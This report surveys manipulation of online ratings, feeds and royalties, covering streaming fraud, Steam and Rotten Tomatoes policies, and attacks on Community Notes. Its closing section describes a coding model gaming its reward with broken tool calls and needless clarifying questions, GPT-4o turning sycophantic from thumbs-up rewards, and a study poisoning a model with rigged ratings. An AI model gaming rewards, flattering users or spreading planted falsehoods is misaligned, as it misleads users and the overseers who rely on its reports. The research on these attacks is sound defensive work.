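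Mezzell's second reason was that Digg had underestimated how strongly established sites hold on to their users. He called competing with them "a race we were never going to win" (TechSpot, 2026). A company that is closing has some reason to prefer an explanation that blames outsiders, and Digg didn't publish the number of genuine users or the share of votes that were fake. Fake votes and a shortage of genuine users probably made each other worse. When there are few genuine votes, fake ones can decide the front page, and a poor front page gives genuine users a reason to leave.

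Some Slashdot readers proposed an entry fee, and one credited a $10 charge with keeping most spam and bots off the forum Something Awful. At that price, 10,000 accounts would cost an attacker $100,000, far more than phone verification does. But a fee would also deter real users, which would do the most harm to a new site that has few of them.

According to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), Reddit, the rival that gained from Digg's first failure, removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day and credits new AI tools with cutting users' exposure to spam by 20%. Some of the manipulation comes from brands that plant posts hoping chatbots will quote them. Like Trustpilot's removal counts, the vote figure leaves out the fakes that nobody caught. It also doesn't show whether Reddit removes fake votes before they influence later voters, as single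 votes did in the random-vote experiment on the site.

### How feeds and payments reward provocation

Engagement farmers can get the same prominence without any fake accounts. A feed predicts which posts will draw reactions and shows those posts to more people. Creators see which of their posts spread and make more like them, which gives the feed more such posts to choose from.

Facebook's experience shows how much depends on the weights. In January 2018, the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful" interactions, such as conversations between friends, over passive reading. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, a like was worth 1 point in the new formula and a substantial comment 30. Suppose 4% of the people who see a calm post will like it and 0.2% will comment, while 2% will like an inflammatory post and 1% will comment:

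| | Calm post | Inflammatory post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and comments worth 1 point each | 0.042 | 0.030 |
| Comments worth 30 points | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The heavier weight for comments moves the inflammatory post from well behind to far ahead, even though readers behave as before. Creators noticed, and the *Journal* reported that staff of one Polish political party told Facebook they had increased their share of negative posts from about half to 80% because of the change. Those figures are the party's own estimate, and it may have found it convenient to blame Facebook, but the staff's account directly describes the learning step of the loop.

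Payment gives people a reason to farm engagement even on subjects they don't care about. In July 2023, X began paying creators a share of the revenue from advertisements shown among the replies to their posts, so a post that started a long quarrel earned more than one that people read and agreed with. In October 2023, X stopped paying for posts that Community Notes had corrected, which made some false claims less profitable but didn't affect posts that were provocative but accurate. A year later, it announced that payments would depend on engagement from paying subscribers instead of advertisements among replies. This makes bots more expensive, since each one needs a subscription before its reactions earn anyone money. However, creators can still earn money by angering real subscribers, and subscribers can still agree to reply to one another.

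### Whether people want what they react to

One defence of engagement ranking is that people react to what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person. For comparison, they also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Users then rated each tweet and said whether they wanted to see more like it. The tweets appeared in random order, and users did not know which list each one came from.

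The table gives the difference between the two lists in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| What users reported | Algorithm's picks compared with the most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
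| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but they liked its political picks less than the most recent political posts. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. So, at least for politics, what holds people's attention differs from what they say they want.

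Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by these stated preferences and took the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Many tweets tied because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the range of views did not narrow.

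The comparison holds constant whom each person follows, which most earlier studies didn't. It may still understate the effect of ranking, because the accounts people follow had already had years to learn what spreads, and their tweets fill the chronological list too. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. X began sharing revenue five months later, so the audit shows that the feed already favoured angry tweets before X paid anyone for them, but it can't show how much payment has added.

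### How royalties turn false plays into money

On a streaming service, a false play can earn money even if it never changes a ranking. Services typically put a fixed percentage of their revenue into a royalty pool and divide it in proportion to plays. If the pool is R, a song has s plays and the whole service has S, the song's owners receive

R × s/S.

Suppose a royalty pool of $1 million covers 200 million plays, or half a cent each. A fraudster adds 2 million false plays of his own songs and collects about $9,900. The pool hasn't grown, so this money comes from everyone else's share. A musician with 100,000 genuine plays receives $495 instead of $500, too small a loss for her to notice. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, points out that companies selling bots present them to musicians as a way to build a following and don't mention that other musicians lose income.

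The best-documented case is that of Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina. Prosecutors set out his methods in the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). He bought email accounts in bulk, used them to open accounts on services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and ran software that played his songs all day. In an email to himself in October 2017, he worked out his income:

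- 52 cloud-computing accounts with 20 bots each made 1,040 bots.
- Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, which came to 661,440 plays.
- At half a cent a play, that was $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

Each bot therefore earned $3.18 a day. If its subscription cost $10 a month, the bot earned that back in just over three days. Smith cut the cost by buying family plans.

Smith's main difficulty was that a song with too many plays attracted attention, so he needed every song to stay obscure, whereas most manipulators want to make one item conspicuous. Spread over 100 songs, 661,440 daily plays come to about 6,600 each, but over 100,000 songs they come to fewer than seven. "We need to get a TON of songs fast," he wrote to two associates in December 2018. By then he was working with the head of an AI music company, which supplied thousands of songs a week and eventually hundreds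 of thousands. Smith invented titles for them, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and artists, such as "Calm Baseball".

The music industry noticed signs of Smith's fraud early. One distributor warned him in March 2018 and planned to withdraw his music that October after several services had complained, and a streaming service accused him in 2019. He denied everything, and the scheme continued until 2024. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on March 19, 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The indictment had alleged that he took in more than $10 million. Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million* reports that he agreed to give up $8,091,843.64.

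Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years in prison. Smith's lawyers argued for no prison time, partly because they said the scheme hadn't really affected any artists (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). Under the royalty formula, each artist lost very little, but together they lost everything Smith gained, so the argument fails even though it sounds plausible. Cooke describes Smith's conviction as the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States. Music companies had told the court that fraudsters see little legal risk, and one sentence after a seven-year scheme may do little to change that.

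### Fraudulent plays on Deezer

Smith was an early user of AI-generated music, which has since become far more common. Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day when it launched a detection tool in January 2025, and almost 90,000 a day by June 2026, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*. AI tracks account for only 1–3% of plays, but up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue, according to Deezer figures reported in Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

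Most fraudulent plays on Deezer go to music that isn't fully AI-generated. If AI tracks get 3% of all plays and 85% of those are fraudulent, AI tracks' fraudulent plays make up 2.55% of all plays, about a third of the 8% that are fraudulent. If AI tracks get only 1% of all plays, they account for about a tenth of the fraud.

Deezer removed AI tracks from its automated and edited playlists to see how many people would still seek them out, and concluded that about 70% of the remaining plays were fraudulent (Michigan Public, 2025). It has now excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). This prevents false plays from getting these tracks recommended, but it also hides AI music that some listeners might have liked. It wouldn't have stopped Smith, whose bots didn't need recommendations to find his songs.

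If a streaming service split each subscriber's fee only among the songs that subscriber played, a bot account could never earn back more than its own subscription. To profit, fraudsters would then have to hijack real customers' accounts, as the Turkish attackers did.

### Outside evidence and different remedies

Elmas and colleagues could expose the fake trends without Twitter's help because the company published its trends, a sample of tweets and notices of deletions. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, so researchers would now struggle to repeat the study. Even with that access, Elmas and colleagues couldn't see logins or network addresses. When 1,887 of the accounts stopped posting on February 1, 2019, they couldn't tell whether Twitter had locked the attackers out or the attackers had run into their own problems. They also couldn't count how many people had seen a trend or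 changed their minds because of it.

Outsiders can measure what a ranking favours if users donate copies of their feeds, as they did for Milli and colleagues. It is harder to find out whether payment makes creators more provocative. X has records of what it paid each creator, so it could compare those who only just qualified for payment with those who narrowly missed out, before and after the payments began. Streaming services also have the best evidence on false plays. Deezer can examine which accounts played a song and when, while outsiders see only the song's total plays and have to trust Deezer's definition of fraud.

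Platforms can deal with false engagement by finding it and refusing to count it or pay for it. They can check for deleted tweets, make accounts more expensive, and hold back royalties until they have checked the plays. To deal with engagement farming, they have to change what they reward instead, for example by giving replies less weight or by ranking posts partly on what users say they want. Banning the most provocative creators wouldn't do much, because others would learn from the same feed.

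Asking users for feedback gives manipulators another signal to fake. A group can agree to press "not interested" on a rival's posts as easily as Digg's users agreed to bury articles. Surveys are safer if the platform picks respondents at random, because an attacker with 1% of the accounts then gets only about 1% of the questionnaires. But surveys yield far too few answers to rank every post, so the platform would have to train a model to predict the rest.

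## What happened when platforms changed how they count users

When a site changes how it counts reviews or votes, researchers can compare manipulation before and after the change. This natural experiment works well only if the site publishes the data needed to measure the effect and changes nothing else at the same time, which is rare.

### Showing a surge of reviews

Until September 2017, visitors to a game's page on Steam couldn't easily tell whether a low score came from one week of angry reviews. Valve then added a histogram of positive and negative reviews over time. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Steam now fighting review bombs with diagrams*, a game with an unusual spike of negative reviews in the past month also got a warning, and readers could choose to see only the reviews from the spike. Valve did not change the score. Wawro (2017) quotes Alden Kroll explaining that the company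 chose to help buyers explore the reviews instead of changing how players could post them.

Valve had already found that review scores usually recovered after disputes about something outside the game, according to Neowin's *Histograms added to Steam's user review system to combat review bombing*. So a recovery after Valve added the histogram in September 2017 is not evidence that it worked. Valve's sales records might show whether the warning reassured buyers or put them off.

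The histogram also did not address users' votes on which reviews were helpful. Two months later, Valve changed how it handled those votes to stop what bit-tech's *Valve tweaks Steam review system to block 'helpful bombing'* (2017) describes as another form of review manipulation.

### Leaving a surge out of the score

Under a 2019 rule, Valve leaves off-topic review bombs out of a game's review score on Steam, but users can change a setting to include them. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores*, Valve counts complaints about licence terms and DRM (software that restricts copying) as off-topic. That is debatable, since DRM can stop a buyer from playing offline.

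Valve's staff can work out what a surge of reviews is about, but they can't read every review. PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* reports that they therefore exclude all reviews from that period from the game's score, including those by ordinary customers. Valve expected this to barely change the score, which is true for games with plenty of earlier reviews.

Suppose two games each have 90% positive reviews. Over two weeks, each gets 1,000 negative reviews from protesters and 200 reviews from ordinary customers. Only 75% of the customers' reviews are positive, because an update recently broke something.

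| Reviews in the score | Game with 4,000 earlier reviews | Game with 200 earlier reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 72.1% | 23.6% |
| All except those two weeks | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| All except the protest | 89.3% | 82.5% |

Valve's rule hides very little about the established game, but it hides a real problem with the newer one.

Valve tested its rule for excluding review surges on the entire history of Steam reviews. It introduced the rule separately from other new features, which makes a before-and-after comparison easier. The test on old reviews shows which surges the rule would have excluded, but not how players react to it.

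### Requiring proof of purchase

By 2017, Steam's scores excluded reviews from people who hadn't bought the game on Steam. This stopped developers from raising a game's score by giving free copies to friends, but it also excluded reviews from people who had paid for the game at other shops.

The film site Rotten Tomatoes used to let anyone rate a film, even before it opened. Trolls used this to attack *Captain Marvel* in early 2019. The site first stopped people from rating films before release, according to CinemaBlend's *Rotten Tomatoes Rolls Out New Policy For Audience Score To Fight Trolling*. On May 23, Rotten Tomatoes (2019) announced that its main audience score for new films would count only confirmed ticket buyers. Anyone could still post a rating, and readers could click to see a score that included everyone's ratings.

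The two changes came within months of each other, so a fall in review bombing wouldn't show which one had worked. Comparing each film's two scores is a better test, much like comparing TripAdvisor with Expedia. But people who pay to see a film usually expect to like it, so the ticket buyers' score may be higher even without trolls.

Rotten Tomatoes collected enough ratings under the rule for it to be practical. Boxoffice Pro's *Rotten Tomatoes Adds More Than 600 Approved Critics in Diversity Initiative* reported that more than 130 films had verified scores within months, based on over 475,000 ratings. That is about 3,650 per film. But the site could confirm only tickets from Fandango, its owner, so someone who paid cash at the cinema couldn't leave a verified rating. Three cinema chains planned to join, but a later Rotten Tomatoes press release still defined a verified rating as one from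 a Fandango customer.

As on Amazon, requiring proof of purchase discourages attacks on a film more than promotion of it, because a studio gets back part of what it spends on tickets for its own film. Rotten Tomatoes gives a "Verified Hot" badge to films with a verified score of at least 90% and enough ratings. A film with 3,650 ratings, 88% of them positive, needs 730 more positive ones to reach 90%. At $15 a ticket, these would cost $10,950, a small amount compared with a major film's marketing budget. This calculation is not evidence that any studio has bought ratings this way, although Amazon sellers did the equivalent by refunding buyers.

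### How Community Notes weighs agreement

Community Notes on X is designed to reduce the weight of organised votes without checking who cast them. Contributors rate one another's notes on posts as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In the first version, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, a note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a group that shared one political view could supply the required ratings by itself.

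Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. This is called bridging-based ranking. Its model predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- i(u) is how generous this rater is.
- i(n) is how helpful the note is, apart from viewpoint.
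- f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The model learns all these numbers from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of each number. The penalty is five times as heavy for i(n) as for the viewpoints, so the model attributes support to shared viewpoint where possible. X publishes a note only if i(n) reaches 0.40, f(n) is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some further conditions.

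Suppose 40 people rate a note, and μ and every rater's generosity are 0.17. After subtracting both, a "helpful" rating leaves 0.66 for the model to explain and a "not helpful" rating leaves −0.34. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the current penalty on i(n) works like about nine imaginary ratings of zero. The model therefore minimises the squared errors plus 9 × i(n)² + 1.8 × f(n)². If the raters' own numbers stay fixed, the results are:

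| Ratings | Note term i(n) | Viewpoint product for a rater at +0.8 | Does i(n) reach 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 raters at +0.8, all "helpful" | 0.15 | 0.48 | No |
| 20 at +0.8 and 20 at −0.8, all "helpful" | 0.54 | 0 | Yes |
| 20 at +0.8 "helpful", 20 at −0.8 "not helpful" | 0.13 | 0.47 | No |

The old rule would have accepted the note in the first row, because every rating was "helpful". In the new model, the best fit for a one-sided bloc at viewpoint a has f(n) = 5 × a × i(n). At a = 0.8, the viewpoint product is 3.2 times the note term. Adding more supporters from that side barely raises the note term, which can't exceed 0.66/4.2, or about 0.16, even with a million of them.

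This protection works only if the model has estimated that the raters share a viewpoint. The limit for a one-sided bloc is 0.66/(1 + 5a²), where a is the bloc's viewpoint, and it falls below 0.40 only if a is more than about 0.36 from zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough notes. If it still treated the 40 partisans in the first row as neutral, their ratings would raise the note term to 0.54.

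Twitter compared the old and new rules in a survey in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Wojcik and colleagues had used this survey to pick the best algorithm, so luck may have inflated the 41% figure. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. Neither survey tested whether organised raters could get a bad note published.

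### Faking agreement between two sides

Attackers can get around the bridging rule by pretending to be both sides. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe an attack in two stages:

1. Each fake account rates existing notes as someone with a chosen viewpoint would. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, so the attacker can train a model to predict a note's viewpoint from its text.
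2. Accounts with different viewpoints then rate the target note as helpful.

Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes and ended up with viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4. They then used real ratings up to January 2025 to estimate how many recent notes such accounts could push over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings.

| Note term before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
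|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues emphasise the 10.7%, but their simulated accounts didn't reach the wider range of viewpoints. The 7.0% is a better estimate for the attack they simulated.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. For a single note, the model in effect plots ratings against raters' viewpoints and fits a straight line, and the note term is the line's height at viewpoint zero. If everyone near −0.5 likes the note and someone at −1 dislikes it, the dislike tilts the line upwards to the right, which raises its height at zero.

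Manipulating one note with ten ratings costs an estimated $30.50, including $3 per account for a phone plan and five cents per rating. This leaves out the ratings that establish the accounts' viewpoints. At 100 ratings per account and five cents each, those would add $50, though the attacker could reuse the accounts.

These estimates cover only the core model. X also looks for groups of accounts that often rate the same notes, and checks whether a note still does well without the most active 0.1% of raters. In response to this research, X added a check that recalculates each note's score using only the ratings it requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X withholds the note. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of roughly $3,000 per note. This figure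 comes from a cost model, not from attacks that X has stopped. Four of the paper's authors work on Community Notes.

### Voting good notes down

Organised raters can also block good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). When about 20% of raters voted down every good note with a particular viewpoint, none of those notes were published, while notes with the opposite viewpoint were unaffected. Blocking 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

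X's code excludes raters who disagree too often with the final decisions. This works while bad raters are rare, but a large enough group changes the decisions and then appears to agree with them.

Five percent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data is about 58,000 accounts, which is a lot to maintain. In a country with 20,000 contributors, 5% would be only 1,000 accounts. The simulation also left 30–40% of good notes unpublished even when there were no bad raters, so its results depend heavily on how Truong and colleagues modelled honest raters.

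Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, agreed with the model's estimates of note quality. In tests on real ratings with simulated attacks added, the method substantially reduced the attackers' effect on scores. It also needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy. As with the influence limiter, patient attackers could gain weight in the model by rating honestly at first.

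Meta also uses a bridging system, and asked its Oversight Board where introducing it outside the United States would be unsafe. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommends initially leaving out countries with a history of large disinformation networks. It also warns that a single scale of viewpoints can misrepresent societies divided by religion, language and caste as well as politics. Two majority groups might agree on a note that harms a minority, and the model would count this as bridging.

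### The cost in speed and coverage

Caution makes Community Notes slow. Under the current penalty, a note with k ratings that average r̄, after adjusting for the raters' generosity and viewpoints, has a note term of about

r̄ × k/(k + 9).

The note needs 14 ratings to reach 0.40 if r̄ is 0.66, and 36 if r̄ is 0.50. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the core model's other conditions and found that 34% had a high enough average but too few ratings. Among the older of these notes, 44% had received no further ratings from eligible raters after their first day, so waiting longer wouldn't have helped many of them.

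*Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites figures showing that notes are published a median of 18.1 hours after the post, while the average post gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours. Part of this delay is the wait for someone to write a note. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that, for posts about health, the first note was written after a median of 10.4 hours, and rating took another 7.2.

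Most notes are never published. X had published 8.3% of them by January 2025, and Meta reports about 6%, according to Truong and colleagues. The share on X fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. These low rates matter because published notes can reduce reshares of misleading posts, by 45–62% in studies Laprevotte cites.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule published about 36,000 additional notes. Notes that both systems accepted were published a median of 0.9 hours earlier. But the standard version guarantees only that one extra hostile rating won't undo the comparison with earlier notes. A version that had to withstand ten such ratings would publish fewer notes.

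### Making accounts harder to get

Contributors to Community Notes need an account at least six months old and a phone number from a trusted carrier. The $3 monthly phone plan in the cost estimate is about 30 times the price of verifying an ordinary fake account on X. Attackers can meet the age requirement by preparing accounts six months ahead. The rules also exclude people whose carrier doesn't qualify, as well as new users, including those who join X because of a crisis and want to help correct rumours about it.

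Identity documents would be harder to fake in bulk, so checking them could make manipulation harder. But the checks would also give the platform a record of who rated what, which could frighten away the people whose local knowledge is most useful. The Oversight Board wants Meta to prove that it can protect contributors' privacy before it introduces notes in repressive countries. It also wants a clear policy on requests from law enforcement.

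In 2026, Reddit began checking whether a human controls an account. Such a check needn't reveal the person's name, but one worker can pass it for many accounts, as with picture puzzles, unless the system also recognises repeat visitors. The check also does nothing against brigading.

### Laws against fake reviews

A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It also covers fake followers, likes and views if the buyer uses them to exaggerate their influence for commercial purposes. Penalties can exceed $50,000 for each knowing violation. The rule would apply to the Amazon sellers who refunded reviewers, but not to players who review-bomb a game out of anger.

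The UK's ban on fake reviews, which took effect in April 2025, also requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court.

Early enforcement relied mainly on warnings and promises. The UK authority secured commitments from Google in January 2025 and Amazon that June, after investigations under older law. The US commission sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. A fall in fake reviews after these steps would be hard to attribute to the law, because at the same time language models were making fakes easier to write and platforms were changing their detectors.

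### Which measures have the best evidence

The measures below are in order of how strong the evidence is that they reduce manipulation.

| Measure | Best evidence | Where manipulation can move |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of purchase | Comparison of real hotel reviews on an open site and a closed one | Refunded purchases and makers who buy their own product |
| Bridging-based ranking | The model's mathematics and tests on real ratings | Accounts that imitate both sides, and campaigns to vote notes down |
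| Costlier accounts and ratings from a random sample | Market prices and a cost model | Hijacked accounts and paid volunteers |
| Excluding surges from scores | Valve's test on its own past reviews | Slower campaigns and complaints that sound on-topic |
| Laws | Too early to measure | Sellers in other countries |
| Histograms and warnings | No measured effect on buyers | Nowhere, since they block nothing |

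Phone checks and surge exclusion are the measures most likely to shift manipulation rather than reduce it, because an attacker can buy better accounts or spread the same reviews over several months. Random sampling is harder to avoid because attackers control what their accounts say but not which notes the platform asks those accounts to rate.

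## AI assistants trained on user feedback

Steam and X use votes to choose among existing reviews and notes, whereas the developer of an AI assistant can use votes to change what the assistant writes. The usual method is preference training, which adjusts a language model so that it gives more responses like the ones people rated highly and fewer like the ones they rated poorly. Many developers pay people to supply the ratings, and some also use the reactions of ordinary users.

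### A coding assistant retrained every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, does this unusually fast. One of its models, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains the model on these reactions with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

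0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor's Tab model learns to show only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of being accepted. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

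False reactions could move a suggestion across that threshold. Suppose genuine users accept a kind of suggestion 20% of the time, so the model learns to withhold it. If fake users always accept it, the overall rate reaches 25% once they supply 6.25% of the reactions. Reaching that share would take very many fake reactions for a common kind of edit, but perhaps only a handful for code that uses an obscure library.

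Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if it finds no serious decline. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%.

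Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work:

- It sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the call was invalid, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write couldn't count against it. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall and changed the reward.

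Nobody was attacking Composer, but an attacker could exploit similar gaps between what the reward measures and what users want. The second problem showed up in an overall statistic. A change that affected only one rare kind of request would barely move that statistic, so this kind of monitoring could miss it. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would have fewer users and so give each one more influence.

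### Honest ratings that misled a model

OpenAI had a larger failure in April 2025, also without an attacker. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the assistant sycophantic. The assistant flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces a model update's sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combines several rewards, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

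Rewarding thumbs-up ratings can favour flattery even when every rater is sincere. Suppose the total reward is a main score plus w times the share of raters who give a thumbs-up. If a frank answer has a main score of 0.8 and a thumbs-up from 60% of raters, while a flattering answer has 0.6 and 90%, the flattering answer wins once w is greater than 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. A group that wanted to push the model in a direction honest raters already favoured would be very hard to distinguish from them.

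OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings alone would have done. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, attributed the problem more generally to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, understood the later account to mean that this was the first update with an additional reward based on those ratings. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called including thumbs-up data at all "risky".

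Automated test results before release were generally good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, since both measured whether people liked the answers.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the assistant's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

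### What developers may do with ratings

Cursor's frequent retraining is unusual. Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other developers trained on fixed datasets or feedback from paid raters, and released a new model every few months. But the largest developers all reserve the right to use ratings from the public.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that people can opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used for training, but if they later rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* similarly allows the company to train on conversations that users of its assistant, Claude, have rated. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, but its page of the same name for commercial products makes an exception for rated conversations. Those customers can switch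 off the rating buttons.

Google collects feedback on its Gemini assistant along with recent chats, and may use it to develop its machine learning, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Specially trained teams review this feedback. For another product, Gemini Notebook, Google says in *What happens when you send feedback* that it does not train its main models directly on a user's content unless the user sends feedback.

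These policies set out what the companies may do with ratings, but not how much weight ratings get. Manipulation would be much harder if a thumbs-up only flagged a conversation for a reviewer, rather than automatically becoming a reward as in Cursor's system, because a false rating would also have to fool the reviewer.

### Teaching a model a false claim

BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay within 24 hours in 2016, after the chatbot posted racist messages. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Tay is weak evidence about training on feedback, because users could also get it to repeat their words on command.

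*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether one ordinary user could teach a model something false through ratings. The attacker can't write the model's answers or edit its training data, but can choose what to ask and how to rate the reply. Like the stronger attackers in the bandit research, the attacker sees the model's choice before responding.

The attacker words a request so that the model gives a true answer about half the time and a false one otherwise, then rewards the false answer and penalises the true one. The model has to give both answers some of the time, because a rating can't reward a false answer that never appears and has little effect on one that always does. GPT-5, which Hillel and colleagues didn't train on the ratings, gave the false answer to such requests 43% of the time. Two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and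 68% of the time.

For the main experiments, they trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training set had 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 10%, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The training method, KTO, uses single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. For each rated answer, it calculates

r = log(the answer's current probability ÷ its probability before training)

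and adjusts the model to reduce the average of

1 − σ(f × β × (r − z)).

f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and β is a fixed setting. The term z measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A thumbs-up raises the answer's probability, and a thumbs-down lowers it. Because σ is never steeper than 1/4, the gradient of a single rating with respect to r is at most β/4 in size, but 200 ratings about the same claim all push in the same direction, so their effects add up.

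Hillel and colleagues then questioned the model without the attacker's special wording. In one test it chose between a true and a false statement, and in the other it wrote its own answer.

| What the attacker promoted | Chose the false or insecure option | Produced it in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about invented animals | 65% (5% before training) | Reverted to its original answers |
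| False financial news | 81% (34% before training) | Reverted to its original answers |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |
| Claims about invented animals, using a second training method | About 11% | 5% |

The 65% figure is for attacks in which the requests also contained the question other users would later ask. Without that question, the figure was 51%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have exposed the attack.

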